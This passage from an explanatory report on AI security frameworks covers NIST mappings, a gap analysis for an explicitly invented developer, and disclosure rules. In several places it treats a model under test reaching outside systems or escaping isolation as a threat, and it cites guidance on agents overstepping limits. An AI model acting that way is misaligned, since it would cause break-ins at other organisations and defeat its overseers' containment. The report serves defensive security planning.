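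Without a mapping, companies tend to do the same work several times. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes organizations that keep separate AI inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports for certification, internal risk management and legal compliance.

Mapping can also reveal gaps, because each standard lacks something that another contains. SP 800-53 has detailed controls on locks, guards and cables, but it won't help much with a model that treats people unfairly, because it is a security and privacy catalog. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society, but it has far less detail on security. To find what is missing, the developer also has to work backward from the standard it hasn't used yet, looking for entries that none of its controls support.

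### What each standard governs

The documents that developers most often map to each other don't all govern the same kind of thing.

| Document | What it governs | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Mainly an information system, though some controls apply to the whole organization | Over 1,000 controls in 20 families |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process: managing AI risks throughout a system's life | Outcomes under four functions |
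| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization: its management system for AI | Requirements in clauses 4 to 10; 38 controls under 9 objectives in Annex A |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organization: its management system for information security | The same clause structure, with its own annex of controls |
| ISO 31000 | A process: managing risks of any kind | Principles and general vocabulary, but no catalog of controls |

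NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Its Govern function covers policies, roles and culture. Map covers a system's context of use and the risks that come with it, Measure covers assessing those risks, and Manage covers acting on them. The framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and only one, "secure and resilient", is mainly about security. A developer could therefore do extensive work under this framework without describing how it protects its model weights. NIST says organizations can use the AI RMF together with its older Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, which applies to information systems of every kind.

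In ISO standards, a management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to run some part of its work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company plans its AI governance, carries it out, checks the results and makes improvements. An accredited body can certify the company, typically for three years with an audit each year. The certificate covers how the company governs AI, so it doesn't establish that any particular model is safe or secure.

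This difference matters when a developer reuses evidence. Suppose its policy requires a manager to approve all access to training systems, but engineers set up a new cluster without the approval step. The policy is still good evidence about the organization, but least privilege (AC-6) is missing on that cluster.

The labels in the table are approximate. Dhiman lists the subject of the AI RMF as the risk management function in one table and as the AI system and its context in another.

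The AI RMF also leaves most of the detail to its users. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a version for banks and insurers, developed by a partnership led by the US Treasury, with 230 controls under the same four functions. The AI RMF itself may soon change. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reported in February that the Commerce Department was preparing "targeted modifications" and that industry groups had asked it to keep the core structure, partly because companies had invested heavily in using the framework. A mapping to the AI RMF should therefore state the version, which was 1.0 in mid-2026.

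### NIST's method for recording relationships

Many mappings state only that two entries are related, so the reader has to work out whether they mean the same thing, one helps to achieve the other, or they merely overlap. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (IR 8477; Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for avoiding this ambiguity.

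The people making a mapping first write down its purpose, including who will use it, which kinds of entries they are comparing, in which direction, and how thorough they intend to be. They then choose one of four styles:

- A **concept crosswalk** records only that two entries are related. It takes the least work. (Many people use "crosswalk" for any mapping.)
- A **supportive mapping** records whether one entry helps to achieve another. It can add that the first is an example of how to achieve the second, is integral to it, or has to come before it.
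- A **set theory mapping** records how much of the content of two entries overlaps.
- A **structural mapping** records which entries belong under which headings, usually within one document.

The set theory style has five relationships. The examples here are invented.

| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | The content is the same | Review permissions every quarter | Review permissions every three months |
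| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | Review employees' permissions | Review the permissions of employees and AI agents |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | Log all access to the cluster | Log access to the weights on the cluster |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has something extra | Review employees' permissions and door passes | Review the permissions of employees and AI agents |
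| No relationship | They have nothing in common | Review permissions | Test the backup generators |

The mapper also needs to state a rationale for each relationship, which identifies what was compared. A syntactic rationale compares the wording of the two entries, a semantic one compares their meaning, and a functional one compares the results of carrying them out. The relationship can depend on which rationale the mapper uses. Scarfone and colleagues compare two NIST outcomes that are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The outcomes intersect syntactically, but they are semantically equal if the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents.

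The US government's change of terminology would also show up as a difference in a word-for-word comparison, although the subject is the same. In January 2026, NIST was planning an overlay for "Predictive AI", which its project page now calls "Predictive SI".

Set theory mapping works best for similar documents, such as two versions of one standard. A supportive mapping is usually better for linking a control to an outcome, because a control is a measure and an outcome is a result. Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a sample, asking other experts to review it, and recording the reason for every link. NIST's National Online Informative References Program is a central catalog of mappings from many specialists, so developers can check for an existing mapping before making their own.

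### One mapping worked through

Under MEASURE 2.7, an outcome in the AI RMF, the organization evaluates the security and resilience of its AI system and documents the results. Enforcing least privilege (AC-6) makes a system more secure but doesn't achieve this outcome by itself, because a developer can limit permissions without checking whether the limits work.

AC-6(7), an enhancement of AC-6, is a better match. It requires the organization to review permissions at regular intervals and remove any that people no longer need. A reviewer could record the link like this:

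| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out how far permission reviews can serve as evidence for MEASURE 2.7 |
| Style | Supportive, because one entry is a control and the other is an outcome |
| Relationship | AC-6(7) supports MEASURE 2.7 |
| Property | Example of |
| Justification | The review examines one part of the system's security and can leave a record of the results |
| Not covered | Network defenses, poisoned data, hostile prompts, resilience and other matters outside the review |

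The last row is the most useful for a gap analysis because it lists what the developer still has to find evidence for, though it is not part of NIST's method.

The property "example of" means that the developer could achieve the outcome without this control, perhaps by hiring testers to attack the system. Another reviewer might choose "integral to", arguing that nobody can properly evaluate the security of a frontier model without finding out who can copy its weights. That choice seems right for a frontier developer but too strict for a small company that rents access to someone else's model, so the stated purpose should include the kind of organization the mapping is for.

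In the set theory style, the two entries intersect. Both involve checking security, but AC-6(7) also requires removing permissions, and MEASURE 2.7 covers many other parts of the system. A reader can't learn any of this from the label "intersects with". Scarfone and colleagues therefore allow most set relationships to be converted automatically into supportive ones but require an expert to re-examine every intersection.

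### What a link doesn't establish

A crosswalk can link two entries that aren't equivalent. For example, one of NIST's sample crosswalks links a Cybersecurity Framework outcome on identifying vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01) to the SP 800-53 control on assessing controls (CA-2). An assessment may well uncover vulnerabilities, but a company could complete one and still miss most of them.

Published mappings often don't say how the items they link are related. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) links kinds of AI threat to entries in the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. Privacy threats, for example, link to MEASURE 2.7 and one other entry. The Treasury partnership's version for banks puts the examination of privacy risks under MEASURE 2.10 instead. Both choices could be reasonable, since stealing personal data from a model is both a security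 and a privacy problem. But Huwyler doesn't say whether a link means that meeting the entry would reduce the threat, or only that someone working on the entry should consider the threat. An auditor would need to know which before accepting the link as evidence.

A link also doesn't show that a company has implemented a control, or that the control is effective. AC-6(7) and MEASURE 2.7 are linked because of what the two texts say, so the link is correct even for a developer that has never reviewed a permission. If a mapping tool colors MEASURE 2.7 green because the catalog contains a linked control, the color doesn't show whether the developer has implemented that control. Even if the tool checks that the developer has a review procedure, the procedure may omit AI agents, or managers may approve every permission without looking.

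A missing link may mean little, as with the empty rows in the earlier attack mapping. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record the strongest direct relationships, because including every weak one would make the mapping too large to be useful.

### Why chains of mappings mislead

A developer may have one mapping from its own controls to SP 800-53 and another from SP 800-53 to the AI RMF. Whether the two can be combined to map its controls to the AI RMF depends on how the items in each mapping are related.

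| A and B | B and C | What follows about A and C |
|---|---|---|
| A is a subset of B | B is a subset of C | A is a subset of C |
| A is a subset of B | B has no relationship to C | A has no relationship to C |
| A is a subset of B | B intersects with C | A may be a subset of C, intersect with it or have nothing in common with it |
| A is a subset of B | B is a superset of C | Any of the five relationships is possible |
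| A intersects with B | B intersects with C | Any of the five relationships is possible |

In the third row, suppose A is a review of employees' permissions, B is a review of everyone's permissions, including AI agents', and C is all the developer's checks on its AI agents. A is a subset of B, and B intersects with C because both include the review of agents' permissions, but A does not overlap with C. If A were instead the review of agents' permissions, the two links would be the same, but A would be a subset of C. The developer therefore cannot tell from the two links alone whether A is of any use for C.

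The case in the fourth row is likely to come up often, because organizations use popular documents such as SP 800-53 as a hub and map other documents to them. A fence and a badge reader can both be part of "control physical access", but that doesn't make one a substitute for the other.

Combining coverage percentages can also mislead. Suppose the developer's controls meet five of B's ten requirements, and five of standard C's ten requirements match five of B's. Multiplying the two halves gives an estimate that the developer already meets 25 percent of C. The true figure from these controls could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, depending on how many of the five B requirements it meets are among the five that match.

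Even the first row is safe only if both links use the same rationale and the same version of B. If one mapper compared meanings and the other compared results, "subset" refers to different things in the two links. Supportive mappings have a similar problem, and Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way B supports C. A chain is still a quick way to find links worth considering, as long as someone then reads A and C side by side. With a plain crosswalk, which doesn't record relationships, the developer can't tell which row of the table applies.

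### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is using mapping to build the AI overlays mentioned earlier, a project once known as COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) and now as COSIS. Its five proposed use cases are:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

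In its annotated outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) starts with its own taxonomy of attacks on AI and maps the attacks and their mitigations to SP 800-53 controls. It then works out which of those controls an organization probably already has, and adapts the selected controls to AI.

For the second step, NIST assumes that the AI system needs only moderate protection and that the organization has implemented the whole moderate baseline. NIST says it will revisit this assumption and has asked for alternatives. The assumption poorly fits a frontier developer, whose model weights would probably require the high baseline. An overlay may also list an enhancement without the basic control it strengthens, because NIST assumes that control is already in place. A developer or reviewer who used the overlay as the only checklist could therefore overlook a missing basic control.

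The outline has draft advice for 11 controls and enhancements, six of which aren't in the moderate baseline. It names 48 more as candidates. None of the 59 are from the personnel security family, although NIST says the list is incomplete and the moderate baseline already includes some personnel controls.

Some of the advice would help a frontier developer now. For AC-6, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline, model-serving service and monitoring agent its own identity, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. It also expects that people and AI agents will need different permissions over the model's life.

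The advice on SC-7(10), the control for preventing data from leaving the system, fits frontier developers much less well. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because it assumes that a leak may do less harm during development and that ordinary IT measures may prevent it. This may be true of the outline's two examples, which predict machine failures and screen job applicants. But a checkpoint stolen during training could be among a frontier developer's worst losses, so the developer should apply SC-7(10) from the first checkpoint onward.

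Judging by its title, the use case for AI developers is the closest fit. It would cover the model artifacts mentioned earlier and link SP 800-53 to NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. In January, NIST planned it as the third of four overlay volumes. NIST intended to release public drafts of the general volume and the predictive AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On October 20, the NIST project page still listed neither draft. The two use cases on agents could help a frontier developer supervise its internal agents, but NIST hasn't published drafts of those either. The SL5 overlay is more relevant to protection against the strongest states.

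Other guidance for frontier developers came out sooner. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for incidents in which AI agents overstep their limits during training and evaluation. One practice is to confirm containment before the agents resume work. The practices draw on NIST's existing incident guidance and refer to the Cybersecurity Framework, so a reviewer with a table of that framework's functions could add most of the practices to the Detect, Respond and Recover rows.

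### An attempt to reconcile three frameworks

Dhiman combines ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the EU AI Act, which is binding law, in a single taxonomy. He extracted and coded the principles, roles, ideas about risk, types of control and evidence requirements in the texts, mapped them across the three documents, and grouped the results. He then compared the taxonomy with problems that earlier writers had reported.

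The taxonomy compares the documents on five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they define risk, what controls they contain and what evidence they require. It groups the controls into eight domains, such as data governance, human oversight and lifecycle monitoring. Each control is linked to its sources and to the evidence for it.

Keeping the layers separate makes legal changes easier to handle. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's main duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. A company using the taxonomy would have to update the deadline for those duties but could keep its controls and evidence unchanged.

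Dhiman says he couldn't fully merge the three frameworks because they differ in legal status. The AI Act is law, ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard that companies can be certified against, and the AI RMF is voluntary guidance with no certification. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't establish compliance with the Act. Only "harmonized standards" adopted under the Act will create a legal presumption that a company complies, and Dhiman treats them as still to come.

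The three documents also define risk differently. Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list. Credit scoring is on that list, so a bank's scoring system is high-risk in law even if the bank's own measurements show little risk. Dhiman keeps the legal classification, the measured risk and the organization's own assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 separate. This is better than averaging them, because a good test result doesn't cancel a legal duty. But none of the three shows how much protection the model's weights need. For example, a credit-scoring model can be high-risk in law but of no interest to a foreign intelligence service.

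Nobody has tested the taxonomy in practice. Dhiman's two worked examples, the credit-scoring system and a hospital system that decides which scans a radiologist should see first, are illustrations without results from a real organization. He doesn't report having a second person code the documents, which would have shown how much the result depends on one reader's judgment. He notes that a separate project on transport systems also arrived at eight domains, and says he derived his independently, but he cites that project to support his choice of domains, so the agreement is weak evidence.

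He proposes applying the taxonomy to a set of real systems and comparing it with separate compliance programs on the number of duplicated controls and the rate at which each approach finds gaps. The rate of finding gaps would be more informative for security. A fair test would need some gaps the testers already knew about, such as a cluster with no permission reviews, so they could count how many each approach missed.

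A frontier developer would probably need to divide the taxonomy further before such a test. It groups security with accuracy and robustness in one domain, so a single entry on model accuracy would make that domain look covered. The control families in SP 800-53, which isn't among the three documents, could serve as subdivisions, giving physical protection, personnel security and access control their own rows.

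## A gap analysis worked from start to finish

Once a developer has chosen its frameworks, it can compare its actual practices with them. NIST's procedure for this uses the current and target profiles described earlier. The example below applies it to an invented company with ten controls.

### NIST's five steps

The procedure comes from *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024). Its companion, *Quick-Start Guide for Creating and Using Organizational Profiles* (NIST, 2024), adds the practical detail.

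1. Scope the profile. The company writes down why it wants one, which systems, suppliers and threats to include, and who is responsible. It can have several profiles with different scopes.
2. Gather information, such as policies, risk priorities, security requirements, tools and job roles.
3. Create the profiles. For each outcome that applies, the company records what it does now and what it intends to do.
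4. Analyze the gaps between the two and write an action plan. Each action needs a priority, an owner, a deadline and resources.
5. Carry out the plan and update the profile, then repeat the steps as often as necessary.

NIST's template is a spreadsheet with the current and target profiles side by side. The current profile has columns for practices, status and a rating, and the target profile has columns for priority and goals.

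NIST fills in one row as an example, for configuration management (PR.PS-01), which means keeping computers on approved settings. The imaginary organization has a policy, last updated in October 2022, but its teams follow it inconsistently. Some systems have no approved settings, and unauthorized changes may go unnoticed. The organization rates itself 3 out of 5 and gives the outcome high priority. It aims to apply approved settings to every system before release, monitor all systems for changes, and automatically open a ticket for each deviation. A reviewer has to compare these goals with current practice to see the gap.

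Companies filling in the template can rate themselves with numbers, percentages or colors, and they can add outcomes of their own. NIST stresses that its outcomes aren't a checklist and that their order doesn't indicate their importance. Each company therefore has to set its own priorities, which NIST calls the "defining feature" of a profile.

A company can create its target profile by copying and adapting a community profile, which is NIST's name for a profile that many organizations share. An AI developer could start from the Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues and set its own priorities.

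### An invented developer

Example Labs and all the facts about it are invented. It trains one large model and sells access to it through an API. It plans to start training a larger model in six months and wants to know what to fix first.

Example Labs' profile includes every system that stores, trains, tests or runs the model, and every contractor with access to them. It leaves out payroll and the company website. The threats are criminals, insiders and the model itself. Example Labs decides not to plan for intelligence services yet, which puts its target at about SL3 on RAND's scale. It records this decision so that nobody later mistakes the result for protection against states.

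The reviewer then reads policies, interviews each team, and checks accounts and logs. She finds ten controls:

- Security policy: the chief executive approved it last year.
- Strong login: all staff and contractors log in with physical security keys.
- Encrypted weights: the training cluster encrypts stored weights, and the engineers who run training hold the keys.
- Limit on outgoing data: network equipment caps how much data can leave the training cluster. One administrator can raise the cap alone.
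- Code review: a second engineer has to approve every change to the training software. For urgent changes, nobody can find records of the approvals.
- Data-source checks: staff screen websites and datasets before copying them.
- Red teaming: testers try to get the model to do harmful things, including hacking. They work on servers with an ordinary internet connection.
- Abuse monitoring: software flags customers who seem to be misusing the model.
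- Incident plan: an on-call team has instructions for containing an attack, and used them in the spring after a thief took an employee's laptop. The plan doesn't cover restoring systems.
- Staff vetting: the company runs background checks on new employees but not on contractors.

She enters these findings in the template. The row for the limit on outgoing data looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
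|---|---|
| Outcome | PR.DS-02: protect data in transit |
| Practices now | A cap on data leaving the training cluster; one administrator can raise it |
| Status | Partly achieved |
| Rating | 3 out of 5 |
| Priority | High |
| Goals | Two administrators with separate login systems approve any change; the security team gets an alert; someone tests the cap every quarter |

No outcome in NIST's framework deals specifically with a model that breaks out of a test, so she adds one: models under test can't reach systems outside the test environment. The practices column for that row stays blank.

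### Three checks in one table

The reviewer now checks the ten controls by function, by stage and by attack. She uses the six stages that Ee and colleagues proposed and picks five attacks: someone uses a stolen login to take the weights, an insider copies the weights, someone poisons the training data, someone tampers with the training software, and a model under test reaches outside systems. She assigns each control to the outcome and stage it mainly serves.

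| Control | Function and outcome | Stage | Attacks it can stop or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy | Govern (GV.PO-01) | No single stage | None of the five |
| Strong login | Protect (PR.AA-03) | No single stage | Stolen login |
| Encrypted weights | Protect (PR.DS-01) | Train and align | None of the five |
| Limit on outgoing data | Protect (PR.DS-02) | Train and align | Stolen login; insider copying |
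| Code review | Protect (PR.PS-06) | Train and align | Tampered training software |
| Data-source checks | Identify (ID.RA-09) | Collect and process data | Poisoned data |
| Red teaming | Identify (ID.RA-01) | Evaluate and mitigate | None of the five |
| Abuse monitoring | Detect (DE.CM-09) | Operate and monitor | None of the five |
| Incident plan | Identify (ID.IM-04); Respond (RS.MA-01) | Operate and monitor | None of the five |
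| Staff vetting | Govern (GV.RR-04) | No single stage | Insider copying |

Five of the six functions have at least one control, and Recover has none. The incident plan appears twice because NIST puts writing a plan under Identify and carrying it out under Respond. If the on-call team had never used the plan, Respond would be empty too. The data-source checks fit ID.RA-09 only loosely, since that outcome covers the authenticity and integrity of hardware and software, not data.

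The coverage figure depends heavily on how finely the framework is divided. The ten controls reach five of its six functions (83 percent), but only 9 of its 22 categories (41 percent) and 11 of its 106 outcomes (10 percent). The last figure slightly understates coverage, because some of the controls also support outcomes other than their main one. Even so, a company that reports coverage by function is choosing the most flattering of the three figures.

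Four of the six stages have a control. Planning has none because nobody has written security requirements for the next model, and staged deployment has none because there is no rule for which test results would delay a release. The policy, the login system and the vetting don't fit any single stage.

By attack, four of the five have a control. Nothing prevents a model under test from reaching outside systems.

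Five controls stop none of these attacks but can still be useful. Encryption protects against drive theft, which isn't one of these attacks, and the incident plan limits the damage after an attack has begun.

The stage column misleadingly shows evaluation as covered because red teaming fills the cell. Red teaming tests what a model can do, but it doesn't contain the model during the test. At Example Labs it adds to the danger, because testers ask the model to hack things on internet-connected servers. A reviewer who checked only functions and stages would probably have missed this gap, which matters because containment has failed at real developers.

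The attack column has a less obvious problem. Stolen login and insider copying each have two controls, but both pairs include the limit on outgoing data. That limit is the only control left if an intruder takes over a computer where an engineer has already logged in with a security key, or if a dishonest employee has passed the background check. A single administrator can switch the limit off, and that administrator could be the insider or the person whose account the intruder has taken over.

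### The gap register

A gap register lists each gap with the information someone needs to act on it. The three checks found four places with no control. The reviewer found three more gaps in existing controls: one person can raise the limit, checks on contractors are missing, and approval records are missing. The entries below are in order of importance.

| Gap | Type | Attacker | Consequence | Owner | Deadline | Remaining risk |
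|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing isolates the test environment | Absent | The model under test | Break-in at another organization | Head of testing | 2 weeks; no hacking tests until then | The model finds a flaw in the isolation |
| 2. One administrator can raise the limit on outgoing data | Weak | Insider; criminal with a stolen login | Permanent loss of the weights | Head of infrastructure | 1 month | Slow copying under the cap; weights carried out on a drive |
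| 3. No vetting of contractors | Weak | Insider | Theft or sabotage | Head of personnel | 2 months | Someone turns dishonest after passing |
| 4. No records of approval for urgent changes to training software | Unproven | Insider; intruder | A hidden change to the model | Head of engineering | 2 months | The second engineer misses a subtle change |
| 5. No recovery plan | Absent | Saboteur; also accidents | Months of lost training | Head of training | 5 months | The backups contain the same tampering |
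| 6. No rule linking test results to release | Absent | Customers who misuse the model | Release of a dangerous ability | Chief executive | Before the next release | Testers miss an ability |
| 7. No security requirements for the next model | Absent | Any | Late and costly fixes | Head of research | 3 months | The requirements leave out a new threat |

The last column is there because closing a gap rarely removes the whole risk. For example, even if two administrators must approve changes to the cap, an insider can still copy the weights slowly enough to stay under it. The chief executive should see this remaining risk before agreeing that the gap is closed.

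To be a full action plan, the register would also need to list each action and the resources it requires, as NIST asks. The second entry would then add the separate login systems, the alert, and the staff time to set them up.

### Ranking the gaps

The reviewer ranks a gap higher if the company couldn't undo the harm, if no other control would prevent it, and if it could happen soon. The missing isolation meets all three criteria. Example Labs can't undo a break-in at another company, no other control would stop the model, and a break-in could happen whenever the testers run a hacking test. The company can easily contain the gap for now by suspending those tests.

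Theft of the weights may well do more harm than a single break-in, so another reviewer could reasonably put the limit on outgoing data first. It comes second here because a thief still has to get past the login system or the vetting. If Example Labs were planning to defend against intelligence services, the login system and vetting would be much weaker obstacles, and the limit would probably come first. The company should start on both at once anyway, because they have different owners.

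The recovery plan ranks fifth because lost training time is expensive but the company can retrain. The missing requirements rank last but are due before the recovery plan, because they are most useful before engineers finish designing the next model, while the recovery plan only has to be ready when training starts.

The order would be quite different if the reviewer had ranked the gaps by how many framework entries each one leaves empty. The missing recovery plan would come first, because it leaves all eight outcomes under Recover empty. The missing isolation leaves one attack without a control, and the missing requirements and missing release rule each leave one stage empty, so these three would tie for second. The other three gaps leave nothing empty, so they would tie for last, including the one that makes the weights easy to steal.

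Using this count also encourages Example Labs to add missing controls rather than fix weak ones. If it closes the four gaps marked "absent", it can report that it covers all six functions, all six stages and all five attacks. Fixing the limit, the vetting and the approval records wouldn't change any of those figures, so a manager whose bonus depended on coverage would have no financial reason to fix them. Weighted coverage, the formula given earlier, has the same problem if the reviewer counts any control as full coverage.

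Counting has the advantage that two reviewers will usually get the same answer. A ranking by consequence depends on judgment, so the register should include the reasons for it. Anyone who disagrees with the order can then argue about those reasons, such as whether the vetting would stop an insider.

### Acting on the register and updating it

Two weeks later, the head of testing says the test servers no longer have an internet connection. The reviewer runs a program on one of them that tries to reach an outside address by several routes. If every attempt fails, she updates the practices, status and rating in the current profile and dates the entry. If she had accepted the report without testing it, she would have reclassified the gap from absent to unproven.

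The repair can create new problems. Testers who can no longer download tools may start bringing them in on portable drives, which can also be used to carry data out. That calls for a new goal in the same row.

After this, NIST recommends monitoring two kinds of figures. Key performance indicators show whether people are carrying out a control, such as the share of urgent software changes with a recorded approval. Key risk indicators show whether the risk is changing, such as the number of attempted outside connections by a model under test. Example Labs could record an approval for every urgent change and still see its risk figure rise if its newer models attempt more outside connections. For gaps that take a long time to close, NIST suggests a plan of action and milestones, which breaks the work into dated stages.

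When a risk turns out to be greater than the company is willing to accept, NIST allows it to update the action plan, the profile or its statement of how much risk it tolerates. The last option lets a company remove a gap from its profile without fixing it. That is sometimes sensible, but the entry should stay in the register with the name of the person who accepted the risk, so that the next reviewer can tell it from a risk nobody noticed.

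Example Labs should also repeat the analysis before the larger model starts training, even if it has closed every gap by then. A more valuable model could attract attackers that the company left out of the current scope.

### The 2023 trial on the White House commitments

In October 2023, Ee and colleagues tried a gap analysis on real material, the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made to the White House that July. They left out an eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, because it was too general. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but they ran into several of the problems that Example Labs has.

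The analysis compared what companies had promised rather than the controls they had in place. A company could have had an excellent recovery plan that no commitment mentioned, so a gap in the commitments didn't show that any company had a gap in its controls. Ee and colleagues also acknowledged that the companies never meant the commitments to be comprehensive.

For the functional check, they assigned each commitment to subcategories of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. The assignments for security testing and for identifying AI-generated content followed a NIST concept note. The table groups the results by category.

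| Function | Categories with a commitment | Categories without one |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 2, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 6 |
| Map | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| Measure | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| Manage | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

Map and Measure did well because most of the commitments were about finding out what models can do and what effects they have. Govern 4 and 5 did fairly well because of the commitments to share information.

The main gaps were in Govern 1 to 3 and most of Manage. Govern 1 to 3 cover clear processes for managing risk, staff with the power to carry them out, and leaders who answer for the results. Manage 1 and 2 include deciding what to do about a risk before release, and Manage 4 includes monitoring and incident reporting afterwards. The companies promised extensive testing, but as Ee and colleagues pointed out, nothing explicitly tied the results to a decision about deployment. A company could have found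 a dangerous ability in testing and released the model anyway without breaking its promise. The same gap ranks sixth on Example Labs' list.

The commitments could be improved even where they did well. Under Map 1.5, for example, UC Berkeley researchers had suggested that developers set limits on the risk they would tolerate, but none of the commitments included such limits.

In the table, a category counts as covered if at least one of its subcategories has a commitment. Ee and colleagues used this measure for Map and Measure and called it "a crude way of assessing coverage". By that measure, Govern 2 and Manage 3 are also covered, but each has only one match, Govern 2 through the commitment on security testing and Manage 3 through the commitment on identifying AI-generated content. Ee and colleagues still listed Govern 2 among the gaps and described Manage as "noticeably absent". That was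 sensible, because a watermark on a picture is little evidence of how a company handles the risks of its models. But it means their conclusions came more from judgment than from the count. The count was also a little uncertain, because a footnote includes Map 1 among the covered categories but the main text and the list of assignments don't.

Ee and colleagues found nothing in the AI Risk Management Framework to match one of the companies' commitments, which was to protect their model weights with cybersecurity and insider safeguards. They said the NIST Cybersecurity Framework would suit it better. This matters because the functional check would have produced exactly the same table if the companies had dropped that commitment. A reviewer can guard against this by listing every control that fits nowhere, since such controls are a sign that the framework itself has a gap.

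In the lifecycle check described earlier, few promises covered the early stages. The only one specific to those stages was a planning-stage promise to research risks to society.

Ee and colleagues didn't check for depth. They said a full analysis would look for several independent measures in each subcategory, but that it would be unfair to expect this of such brief commitments when the field was so young.

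They didn't run a threat-based check either, because they had too little material for one. The five attacks from the Example Labs table suggest roughly what one might have found. The commitment to cybersecurity and insider safeguards applies to stolen logins and insider copying. It might also have made the training software harder to tamp with, though its stated aim was to prevent theft. None of the seven commitments, at least as Ee and colleagues summarize them, deals with poisoned data or with containing a model during tests. The lifecycle check had already pointed toward the missing protection for data. It missed the containment problem because two commitments fell under evaluation, which made that stage look covered.

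## What developers must disclose, and what their published frameworks leave out

Unlike the reviewer at Example Labs, who could read logs and question staff, an outsider usually has only the documents a developer publishes. Until recently, developers mostly chose what to put in them. California, New York and the European Union now have rules on what large developers must write down about security. The rules differ in how much protection they require and who can read the details.

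### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces this wording in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the topics the framework must cover include cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of using models internally. Developers must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

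SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security practices and follow that description, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer can therefore comply with weak practices if it describes them accurately. The cybersecurity topic covers only model weights, so a developer could address it fully without mentioning who can read its research code or edit its training data.

The penalties may even encourage vagueness. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. A developer that promises to review all access to the weights every quarter commits a violation if it misses one review, so promising only "appropriate" reviews is much less risky.

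The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its definition includes the theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that part of the definition to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just describe them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, favored this approach in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) because it would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. New York later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, so descriptions of the 2025 bill are a poor guide to what developers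 will have to do.

### The EU code's list of security measures

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum, though a vague one. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to. A developer that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

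Under the code, a developer first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to resist. It must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it expects given its models' current and expected capabilities. A developer whose model would interest an intelligence service should therefore presumably include states.

The code then lists measures under five headings.

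| Heading | Objective | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep intruders out of the company's network | Multi-factor login; phishing filters; rules for portable drives; regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | Stop people from copying or reading weights in storage, in transit or in use | A register of every copy; alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; 256-bit encryption; confidential computing where appropriate |
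| Interfaces to the weights | Stop theft through software that can reach the weights | Access only for approved people and programs, with regular audits; security reviews of the code; limits on output rates |
| Insider threats | Stop theft or sabotage by staff, or by the model itself | Background checks; training; sandboxes around models; checks for tampered training data |
| Assurance | Find out whether the other measures work | Outside security reviews; red teaming; bug bounties; a team that monitors alerts |

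A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, it might not need alerts about copying to unmanaged devices if it keeps the weights on a network those devices can't join. It may also phase in measures as its models become more capable. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain very little by stealing it.

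Substituting controls is sensible because no list suits every company, but the developer is the first to judge whether its substitute is good enough. A reviewer should ask for the reason for each substitute and a test of whether it works.

The code's list would have helped Example Labs, which didn't vet contractors or isolate the models it was testing. But the list might not have revealed that a single administrator could raise the limit on outgoing data, because the code calls for such limits without specifying who may change them.

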